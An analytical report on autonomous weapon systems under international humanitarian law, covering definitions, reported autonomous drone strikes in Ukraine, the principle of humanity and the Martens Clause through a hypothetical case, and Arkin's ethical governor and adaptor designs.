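# Human judgment and the principle of humanity in autonomous weapons with no human in the loop

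## Autonomous weapons and the law that governs their use

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Examples range from the land mine, which is old and very simple, to new drones that fly towards a city and select a target using a camera and a small onboard computer. Both fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. IHL is based on the assumption that people make the judgments it requires, but with an AWS, people make their last judgment before they know exactly what the weapon will strike.

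One proposed remedy is to give the machine ethical inputs, such as coded rules, expert judgments, or examples of restraint, that might make its conduct humane. It is unclear whether commanders could rely on the machine to treat people humanely after it had learned from these inputs, and who should answer for a wrongful death when no person chose the victim.

### From activation to attack

Much of the debate starts from the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and works to protect people in war. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines AWS as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed,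 weight or sound. The system compares these readings with a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack. If they match, the weapon fires or detonates.

A profile describes a type of target, such as a kind of military vehicle with a certain infrared signature and speed. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the particular vehicle or person that will trigger it, and will probably not know when or where the strike will come or who else will be nearby. Unlike a soldier who fires a guided missile at a chosen tank, a soldier who activates an AWS has in effect agreed to strike whatever fits the profile, anywhere the weapon can reach, for as long as it stays active. This matters more in a town, where many objects could match a camera profile for a truck or a person, than over open sea, where few objects give the same radar reading as an incoming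 missile.

None of these steps requires artificial intelligence (AI). In a mine, a pressure plate does all the sensing and matching. Some newer weapons do the matching by machine learning. A programmer writes the rules of ordinary software step by step, but in machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, such as thousands of images labeled "river", "military truck" or "person", and the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. The resulting model gives a new image a score for each category, and the designer decides how high a score must be to trigger an attack. Nobody wrote the rule that the model applies, and often nobody can state it. Kramer (2026) noted in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that such a system can manage situations its makers did not foresee, but that no one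 can fully predict what it will do.

### Disputes over the definition

On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN forum in Geneva where states discuss lethal autonomous weapons, adopted its own definition by consensus in paragraph 25 of its report. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, had firmly supported the draft paragraph. The GGE's and ICRC's definitions overlap heavily, but only the GGE's is limited to lethal systems.

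The scope of the agreed wording is still disputed. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari is concerned about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to functional integration, which brought a component into the definition only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery was excluded, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new phrase, Sari argues, a loose and shifting network of sensors, software and launchers could count as one weapon system. The word "capable" extends the definition further, to parts that merely could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review such parts for legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on targeting. The GGE's chair told delegates that "operating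 together" means the same as functional integration.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also find "capable" too broad, but for a different reason. An interceptor built only to destroy missiles can kill someone when the debris lands on a town, so it passes the GGE's test. They contrast a "standard" view of AWS with a more "demanding" one. Under the standard view, which the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the US Defense Department share, a weapon need only be able to select and engage targets by itself. This includes land mines and, unless weapons are limited to artefacts, combat dogs. Some narrower definitions also require that the machine learn while in use. A British military doctrine of 2017 required that it understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed Britain to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any.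 Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain chose the definition to make that statement true.

They prefer a plain base definition to which lawyers or engineers can add detail for the purpose at hand, which seems sensible. The standard view is the better base for questions of humane treatment and blame, because a person in front of the weapon is in the same danger whether or not the machine understands anything.

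### The human in, on or out of the loop

Three phrases describe people's role once a weapon is running. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody is watching to stop it.

A weapon with a human on the loop counts as an AWS, but one with a human in the loop does not. The US Defense Department's definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is less clear. According to *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, the difference is one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. A commander can switch the gun off, but the gun finds and shoots its targets alone. The US Navy's Phalanx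 gun and Israel's Iron Dome also allow for human control, but a person's ability to follow events and react is much more limited than the machine's, and a supervisor with no time to notice a mistake is effectively out of the loop.

Much of the military AI in the news falls outside the definition of AWS. Decision-support systems are not AWS because they recommend targets or actions to a person who then decides, however much weight that person gives to the advice. The ICRC also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already picked. AI navigation alone therefore does not make an AWS of the ground robot that a Ukrainian brigade sent on a combat mission in Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot credits AI-assisted targeting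 with a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, but a human pilot was carrying out the attack. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes an operation without infantry and cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

### What is in use

Armed forces have had AWS for decades and mostly use them within tight limits. According to the ICRC, these weapons are typically used against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of them stay in one place, and in almost all cases an operator supervises in real time. The standard examples are close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems, which guard vehicles in a similar way.

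Armies have laid mines with far less restraint than they have used other autonomous weapons, and an anti-personnel mine kills whoever steps on it. The consequences led states first to restrict such mines and then to draw up a treaty banning them. Killing without a human decision at the moment of attack is therefore not new, but the ICRC sees the range of targets and settings changing as armed forces invest in swarms and in "offensive" AWS such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike.

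Evidence that these newer weapons have killed people is recent and comes largely from the war in Ukraine. The strongest case is from Zaporizhzhia, in the south-east of the country, where a small Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to this gas station, and that once close it picked its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

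Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the grounds for that conclusion. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them. They also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They said they could also view the code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack.

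These points are not equally strong evidence of autonomy. A drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no antenna either, so radio silence alone does not show that a machine selected the target. The code could show this, but only the Ukrainian side's description of it is public. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other drones, and the wreckage of the drone that killed does not appear in the newspaper's report. On balance, the evidence that the drone acted autonomously is good, but it depends on the account of one party to the war.

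Even on the Ukrainian account, the drone did not select people to kill. It was searching for a gas tank and hit something else on the way after failing, The Insider reports, to get around a building near the gas station. Humans chose the station as the target. That choice does not exclude the drone from the definition governments had drafted some months earlier. The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) still covers a weapon when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. But if the station was a civilian object, the people who sent the drone there bear much of the responsibility for the wrong.

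Zaporizhzhia may not be the first such attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judges in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found that the V2Us they examined had no parts for operator control but had enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones appeared to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups by visual markings. CSIS mentions civilian casualties, a term that can include the wounded. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

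The best-known claim about the Ukrainian side is much weaker. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, described a test from two years before. He said that quadcopters had flown to the front line and switched to a "Terminator Mode" in which they attacked anything they found. There was no video and no link to the drones. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The conclusion that the autonomous drones had killed them was an inference from the bodies, which is thin evidence on a front line where soldiers die from many causes. Accounts also differ on whose drones they were. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone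 Killed Russian Soldiers* calls them Kokhanovskyy's own aircraft, while *Ukraine's one-time test* says that the test did not involve the company he now runs.

Ukrainian policy is also unclear. Company representatives at the same press event said that the government bans AI in the final stage of an interception. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine's armed forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

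Manufacturers' forecasts warrant even more caution. In BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk suggests that thousands of autonomous interceptors could be in place by the end of 2026, but a deputy defence minister replies that no such system exists yet, though some devices have parts of one. The interceptors would in any case target other drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer with Ukraine's National Guard says that both armies can carry out autonomous attacks but do not do so widely.

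### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Apart from the law on mines, IHL has no rules made specifically for AWS, so the general rules on attacks apply. The three most important are set out in Additional Protocol I, chiefly in Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57, and are also part of customary law. They apply alongside the principle of humanity, which limits suffering in war and forbids harm not needed for a legitimate military purpose.

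Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected from attack and lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, while fighters gain it when they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. A person's status can therefore change in moments, but a stored target profile will not change with it. An object's status can change too. A tank remains military by nature, but a civilian bus, in the ICRC's example, may carry troops for a time and then go back to carrying ordinary passengers.

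The law also prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A later edition of the ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that this ban would probably cover a machine-learning weapon whose functioning can change after the attack has begun, because its user could not foresee when or how it would apply force.

The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule allows some attacks on lawful targets that will kill civilians, and it sets no ratio of harm to advantage. Someone has to compare the two, although they are unlike things and the advantage depends on the state of the battle at the time. A weapon's sensors may count the people near a target, but they cannot measure the military advantage of destroying it at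 that time.

Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. Article 57 addresses several of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. The duty to call off an attack is hard to reconcile with a weapon that has no human in or on the loop, because nobody can call off the attack after activation.

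Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an AWS begins when someone activates the weapon or only when a target triggers it. The ICRC takes the first view, arguing that activation is the last point at which a human can make the assessments the law requires. On this view, users must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on targets, place and duration. An anti-missile gun on a warship at sea can plausibly meet that standard, but it is much harder to see how a drone looking for people in a town could.

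## What the principle of humanity requires in targeting

Commanders who must be satisfied in advance that every strike will be lawful need to know what the law requires for everyone the weapon may strike, including enemy fighters. Distinction and proportionality protect civilians, while the principle of humanity also protects fighters. The principle takes two legal forms. One is the limit on force found in military manuals. The other is the Martens Clause, a broader and much vaguer treaty provision that keeps people protected by custom, humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies.

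### The limit in military manuals

The British military manual of 2004 gives typical definitions of military necessity and humanity. Military necessity permits only the force needed to make the enemy submit as early as possible, with the least loss of life and resources. Humanity "forbids the infliction of suffering, injury or destruction not actually necessary" for legitimate military purposes. The ICRC quotes both definitions in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) and points out that both principles rule out harm that has no military use. They conflict only when an attack serves a military purpose, and specific rules such as proportionality then determine the balance between them.

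The idea goes back at least to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to do this. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) named distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering as the two "cardinal principles" of humanitarian law. It defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives".

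This test allows a great deal of killing, because killing enemy fighters usually serves a military purpose. The attacker's feelings are irrelevant to it. A gunner causes the same harm for the same purpose whether he fires with hatred or regret, so a machine without feelings could in principle pass the test.

Applying the principle of humanity takes judgment. The ICRC considers it impossible to determine beforehand exactly how much force a situation will require, and wants commanders to decide based on their assessment of the circumstances. If no human is in or on the loop, someone has to make that assessment before the circumstances arise.

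### Readings of the Martens Clause

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the Martens Clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. *Heed the Call* (2018), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes the clause as a way to break a deadlock over occupied territory. The great powers wanted a treaty that spelled out the rights of occupying armies, while smaller states thought the proposed text protected civilians too little. The clause allowed people who resisted an occupier to claim some protection even where the treaty did not mention them. A minority of historians think Martens was serving the interests of the Russian empire.

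The modern version of the Martens Clause is in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I. In cases that no treaty covers, it protects civilians and combatants under custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether autonomous weapons are such a case. Human Rights Watch argues that they are, because existing law applies to them only in general terms. Its critics reply that the general rules, together with treaties on weapons such as land mines, cover autonomous weapons well enough.

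There is more disagreement about what the clause does once it applies. On the narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still binds states where a treaty has no applicable rule. Britain argued for this reading before the International Court of Justice, saying that anyone who thought nuclear weapons illegal had to point to a customary rule against them. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are legal standards in their own right, and a weapon that violates either is unlawful even if no other rule forbids it. Human Rights Watch has a good textual objection to the narrow reading. Custom binds states with or without the clause, so the words about humanity and conscience would add nothing.

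Both sides can cite the nuclear weapons opinion. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of such weapons. The judges held that the Martens clause is part of customary law, which binds every state, and called it an "effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". But they used it only to confirm that existing humanitarian law applied to a weapon invented after most of that law, and did not hold that humanity or public conscience alone made nuclear weapons unlawful. They could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. If the clause did not settle the matter for a weapon that can destroy a city, it is hard to see how it could outlaw a drone with a small warhead.

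*The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000) contains the clearest judicial statement of a middle position. In that case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried six men over the April 1993 attack on Bosnian Muslims in the village of Ahmići. The ICRC's *Charges*, a casebook extract from the judgment, contains the main reasoning. The judges refused to treat humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law, because international practice contradicts that idea, but required courts to refer to both whenever a rule is "not sufficiently rigorous or precise".

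The judges then applied the principle of humanity to the duty to take precautions, whose loose wording leaves attackers a lot of discretion. They interpreted it so that attackers had as little discretion, and civilians as much protection, as possible. For example, they said that a series of attacks, each in a grey area between lawful and unlawful, may together be unlawful because of the cumulative harm to civilians. This could matter for autonomous weapons, because one doubtful strike near a house may be hard to condemn, but if hundreds of drones run the same software and carry out the same kind of strike, the harm adds up and is foreseeable.

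The judges also thought the demands of humanity could help create new customary rules even where state practice is "scant or inconsistent". On that basis, they found that a ban on reprisals against civilians bound even states that had never accepted it by treaty. This partly supports the broad reading.

The judgment's authority is limited, however. It came from a trial chamber, which held that judicial precedent is not a binding source of law. The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, also published an article on the Martens Clause that year, and Human Rights Watch cites that article as its example of the middle reading. The judgment and the article should probably count as one opinion.

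Human Rights Watch argues that states must at least consider humanity and public conscience when they assess a new weapon, which makes moral concerns legally relevant. This argument does not depend on the broad reading. Human Rights Watch derives two demands from the principles of humanity. One is humane treatment, which requires the compassion to want to spare people and the judgment to know how. The other is respect for human life and dignity, which requires anyone who kills to understand the value of the life they are taking. A machine has no compassion and cannot understand death, so Human Rights Watch concludes that it would violate human dignity even if it protected life adequately.

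These demands go well beyond the manuals. Human Rights Watch takes its account of compassion partly from dictionaries and the Red Cross movement's fundamental principles, which are weak authority for the law on attacks. The treaty rules on humane treatment it cites mostly protect people who are already out of the fight or in enemy hands. No rule requires a gun crew to feel compassion before it fires on enemy soldiers.

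Its argument from history is better. In the 1990s, the ICRC, UN agencies and campaigners condemned blinding lasers as inhumane, and in 1995 states agreed to ban them. Appeals to humanity can therefore lead to new law, although in that case states still had to write the rule.

Public conscience is even harder to establish than humanity. In a 2017 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of AWS, explains why opinion polls are a poor guide to it. Nobody can yet survey the whole world reliably, answers change with the wording of the question, and few respondents know much about the weapons. Expert opinion has a different problem, because many experts come from the powerful countries developing the weapons and have close ties to the military. Sparrow would look instead to the conclusions of open and inclusive public debate, though he does not claim to have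 established them.

The middle reading has the best support. It gives the words of the clause some effect, and it fits what the two courts did better than either alternative. On this reading, the clause cannot outlaw autonomous weapons by itself, but when a rule on attacks is unclear, it favours the interpretation that protects people more.

### The limping man

In a hypothetical case, a commander activates an autonomous drone to search the edge of a village for armed fighters for two hours. Its target profile is a person carrying a rifle. Nobody watches the video or can call the drone back. After seventy minutes, the drone matches a limping man with a rifle to the profile. He then drops the rifle, but the drone is still about to attack.

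When the target is a member of the enemy's armed forces and no civilians are nearby, distinction and proportionality cause no difficulty, but killing him could still be inhumane in three senses. It could break a specific rule, such as the ban on attacking someone who has surrendered. It could be needless, using more force than the situation requires without breaking any settled rule. Or it could be lawful but merciless.

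### Attacks that break a specific rule

Suppose the man drops the rifle and raises both hands. He is now hors de combat, and Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking him. The article protects people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. An attacker who fails to recognise their condition still breaks the rule if the circumstances should have made it plain.

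The case is less clear if a limping soldier drops his rifle but does not raise his hands. A limp does not make him hors de combat, because someone with a sprained ankle can still shoot. But if he has lost so much blood that he collapses beside the rifle, Article 41 protects him even though he has made no signal. Dropping the rifle is not enough either, because he may have stumbled or be reaching for a pistol. If he hobbles away towards some trees, he is retreating, and the law does not protect a retreating soldier who can still fight and has not surrendered.

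Other rules could make the strike unlawful regardless of his condition. Article 40 prohibits denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis. A commander who deliberately set the drone to strike people with their hands up would break this rule even before the drone found anyone. It is more debatable whether a commander denies quarter by sending a drone that cannot recognise surrender, because artillery shells cannot recognise it either and armies use them lawfully.

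Article 35 bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. A related rule in a protocol to a 1980 weapons convention bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because such fragments make wounds harder to treat without making the weapon more useful. If the drone carried such a warhead, using it against the man would be unlawful even if he were still shooting.

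These rules are easiest to apply to prisoners. The Case Matrix Network, an online resource on international criminal law, reproduces part of the trial of Günther Thiele, a German lieutenant in the Second World War. Thiele's men captured a wounded American officer, and Thiele passed on a captain's order to kill the prisoner. Nobody involved could have doubted that the American was out of the fight. A drone is more likely to encounter people during the few seconds in which they surrender or collapse, when their status is hardest to judge.

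### Killing where capture is possible

Now suppose the man keeps his hands down. He is not badly hurt, and he dropped the rifle because it had jammed. Six soldiers from the drone's side are waiting behind a wall. He is limping straight towards them across open ground and has not seen them. They could take him prisoner at almost no risk, but the drone kills him first.

Lawyers disagree about whether it is lawful to use more force than necessary against a lawful target. In section IX of its 2009 guidance, the ICRC argued that such force "must not exceed what is actually necessary" for a legitimate military aim, given the situation at the time. It cited a maxim of Jean Pictet, a former ICRC vice-president, that soldiers should not wound an enemy they can capture, or kill one they can stop by wounding.

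In the ICRC's view, it would "defy basic notions of humanity" to kill an enemy where there is manifestly no need for lethal force. But the ICRC accepts that troops need not take extra risks to capture an armed enemy alive, and that in large battles between organised armies the principle of humanity will rarely add anything to the specific rules. The principle matters most where a force controls the area and is going after particular people, as police do. One of the ICRC's examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an air force by phone. The civilian is probably a lawful target, but if the other side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to make an arrest without danger to anyone.

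Section IX caused one of the sharpest disputes in the modern law of targeting. W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer who had taken part in most of the ICRC's expert meetings, withdrew his support, as did many others. Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, sets out Parks's reasons in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Traditionally, the law has presumed that attacking an enemy combatant is necessary, so an attacker who has established the target's status need not pass a second test. Additional Protocol I requires a "definite military advantage" only for attacks on objects. Parks, who knew a lot about ballistics, also argued that even high-velocity rifle bullets often fail to stop a person, and that soldiers who pause to consider using less force may die as a result.

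In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, reaches much the same conclusion as the ICRC by a different argument. He reads the ban on unnecessary suffering in Article 35 of Additional Protocol I as a ban on manifestly unnecessary killing. He also argues that completely defenceless fighters at the mercy of their enemy count as hors de combat under Article 41, even if they have not surrendered.

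Some of Goodman's invented cases resemble that of the limping man. In one, a fighter who has lost his last weapon crouches, surrounded by enemy riflemen, and shouts that he will not surrender. In another, a man with a handgun is hiding at the bottom of a well without food or a rope, and soldiers under no time pressure kill him with grenades. Goodman later restated his rule on Lawfare, a US website on national security law. It applies, for example, when capture would be just as effective and would put the attacking forces at no risk.

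Goodman's critics disputed both the rule and the evidence for it. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, argue that soldiers may use lethal force against enemy fighters as a first resort until those fighters are hors de combat. They added on Lawfare that the text of Article 41 contains no duty to use the least harmful means, and that Goodman relies mostly on commentators, although states make international law. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) examines a passage by one of these commentators, Meyrowitz, and finds that it concerns weapons that leave wounded soldiers certain to die after the battle, not a choice between killing and capture. Goodman acknowledged on Lawfare that his opponents hold the dominant view.

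State practice offers only limited support for the position of Goodman and the ICRC. Israel's High Court of Justice has ruled that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if they can use a less harmful means, such as arrest. But the ruling covered civilians rather than regular soldiers, and the judges thought arrest most practical in territory that an army already occupies.

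The ICRC also reports that nobody at its expert meetings claimed a right to kill where there was manifestly no military necessity. This probably doesn't mean the experts agreed, because anyone who thinks that a fighter's status makes an attack necessary can reject such a right and still approve of the drone strike on the limping man.

On balance, a general duty to capture is not settled law. The narrower claim, that soldiers may not kill an enemy they could plainly capture without any risk, is more plausible, but states have not clearly accepted that either. Most specialists would therefore probably call killing the limping man in front of the patrol lawful, even though it is needless. But if Goodman is right about Article 41 and the man counts as defenceless, the strike breaks a specific rule.

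Drones change this argument in two ways. Parks's practical objection was that soldiers endanger themselves by hesitating. If a drone waits thirty seconds and the man shoots it down, only equipment is lost, so there is less reason to fire early. But a drone cannot take prisoners, so a duty to capture would apply only when troops were close enough to do so. In the example, the duty applies because of the patrol behind the wall, which the drone may be unable to detect.

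### Lawful but merciless attacks

Without the patrol, the nearest friendly troops are twenty kilometres away, and the drone kills the man as he limps home. He had not surrendered, he could still fight, and nobody could have captured him. If he had lived, he might well have been back with his unit in a week.

This attack satisfies even the ICRC's section IX, because killing the man removes an enemy fighter and no gentler method would do so. It would probably satisfy Goodman as well. Yet a soldier who saw through a rifle sight that the man was unarmed and in pain might have let him go. IHL would have allowed this, because it permits attacks on enemy fighters but does not require soldiers to attack every fighter they see.

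That discretion largely disappears when a commander activates an AWS. The drone will attack everyone who matches its target profile, including people whom a soldier might have spared. Human Rights Watch is concerned about this loss because, it writes, people's instinctive resistance to killing can lead them to go beyond what the law requires. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012), Mark Gubrud, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, similarly feared machines "mercilessly extinguishing human lives" under programs that embody only military doctrine and the logic of states.

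Little in the law counts against such an attack. The manuals' version of the principle allows the attack, since the death serves a military purpose. The middle reading of the Martens Clause does not prohibit it either, because no rule here is unclear enough to need interpreting. Only the broad reading could make the attack unlawful, and only if humanity requires something like the compassion that Human Rights Watch describes. The case for sparing the man is therefore mainly moral, and people can reasonably disagree about how much weight mercy deserves in war.

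Designers who want a humane weapon would have to decide which attacks it should avoid. To comply with the settled rules, it must recognise surrender and incapacity. To avoid needless killing, it would also need information on where friendly troops are and whether they could safely capture the target. Mercy would require it to spare some people whom its commander may lawfully kill, and the law doesn't specify whom to spare.

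## Writing humane constraints into weapon software by hand

A designer who has decided which attacks a weapon should avoid can try to write explicit rules against them into its software. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the first detailed attempt with funding from the US Army Research Office and described it in a 2009 book. He believed that robots might eventually fight more humanely than soldiers.

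Arkin's design is now mostly of historical interest. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use it, and Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quoted Arkin describing the first steps as "very preliminary". But anyone can read the design's rules and easily see what they leave out.

### The ethical governor

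The main component is the "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as a "bolt-on" part between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out.

When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission orders allow attacks) or close to a medical facility. It then tests the proposed action against prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from IHL and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when to fire), while the obligations come only from the rules of engagement.

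Each rule has a description for human readers, a setting that turns it on or off, and a logical form. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the logical form is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". A target counts as discriminated once the robot has identified it with enough certainty. If both conditions are true, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the operator.

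Even if no prohibition applies, the robot may fire only when the rules of engagement oblige it to. Arkin explained in an interview with Fondazione Bassetti that he starts by assuming the robot may never use its weapon by itself, then adds the conditions under which someone has obliged it to fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) that this requirement helps to establish responsibility, because the operator must read and accept every such obligation before the mission.

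The last step is a search through the available weapons, targeting patterns and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little collateral harm. The whole firing condition is:

Fire ⇔ A ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

A means that people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that there is a military need. D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition and each O is an obligation. The robot can fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so it never fires if the list of obligations is empty. P means that the search has found a way to attack whose expected civilian harm is acceptable given the target's importance.

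Suppose the drone that found the limping man had this governor. If he raises his hands and the sensors register a surrender, a prohibition applies, and the drone notifies friendly forces so that they can take him prisoner. If he keeps his hands down and limps towards the patrol, no settled prohibition protects him, and an order to engage enemy fighters in the area would oblige the drone to kill him. A commander who shared the ICRC's view could add a rule against killing people whom nearby troops can safely capture. Someone could also write a rule of mercy in this format if they could state the conditions under which it applies.

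Arkin and colleagues concede that their robot has no model of compassion, but argue that it shows compassion by obeying the law, because lawmakers have already written much of that compassion into the law. This is a fair reply about prisoners and the wounded, whom the law protects, but it doesn't help a man whom the law allows the robot to kill.

### What the simulations tested

The team built a prototype in MissionLab, a program for simulating robot missions. In one run, based loosely on a real event, an unmanned aircraft found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The control software proposed an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The mourning played no part in the decision, so that prohibition would not have applied if the same soldiers had been carrying the coffin along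 an open road.

A harder run placed an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. In the team's invented statistics, a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance of success against a small convoy and a 500-pound bomb had a 90% chance, but the bomb could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The governor chose a release point for the bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

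The search began with the most effective weapon and moved to a weaker one only if every release point for the first was forbidden or too harmful. So it found the least harmful place to drop the bomb but did not check whether a missile would have spared the taxi. A commander might reasonably reject a missile with a 20% chance of success, but Article 57 requires attackers to consider less harmful means.

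The prototype used a table of five levels of target importance and four levels of collateral damage to determine how much harm was too much. At the lowest level of importance, the table allowed no collateral damage. At the highest, it allowed even "high" damage, so no attack on a top-ranked target could be disproportionate under the table. The entries were hypothetical, but any such table sets fixed limits on civilian harm for each level of military advantage, and the proportionality rule contains no such limits.

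These runs showed that the software followed its rules when it had the right facts. The robot had correctly identified the enemy before the governor acted, so neither run tested whether its sensors could tell a soldier from a mourner. The runs also did not test whether the rules matched the law.

### The ethical adaptor

A companion component, the "ethical adaptor", responds after an attack. If a strike does more harm than the robot predicted, the adaptor raises a number that the team called guilt and withdraws weapons as the number grows. The team made clear that the robot feels nothing. They borrowed the formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

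Guilt added = a × (β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

The four numbered β terms count friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance justified, and building damage beyond that limit. Their weights, the σ terms, were infinity, 1, 50 and 25 in the demonstration. The factor a depends on the mission's importance and was 1 for low, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The worked example omits θ, a threshold that someone sets for the robot before the mission, and τ, an adjustment from the operator.

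In that example, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. Troops on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects serious damage to a nearby building. Each kind of harm counts as one step above the prediction, so the guilt added is 0.75 × (0 + 2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 57.75. This is above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with a missile and again harms more civilians than predicted, which raises its guilt to the maximum of 100. The adaptor then disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission, though the helicopter can still fly as a scout.

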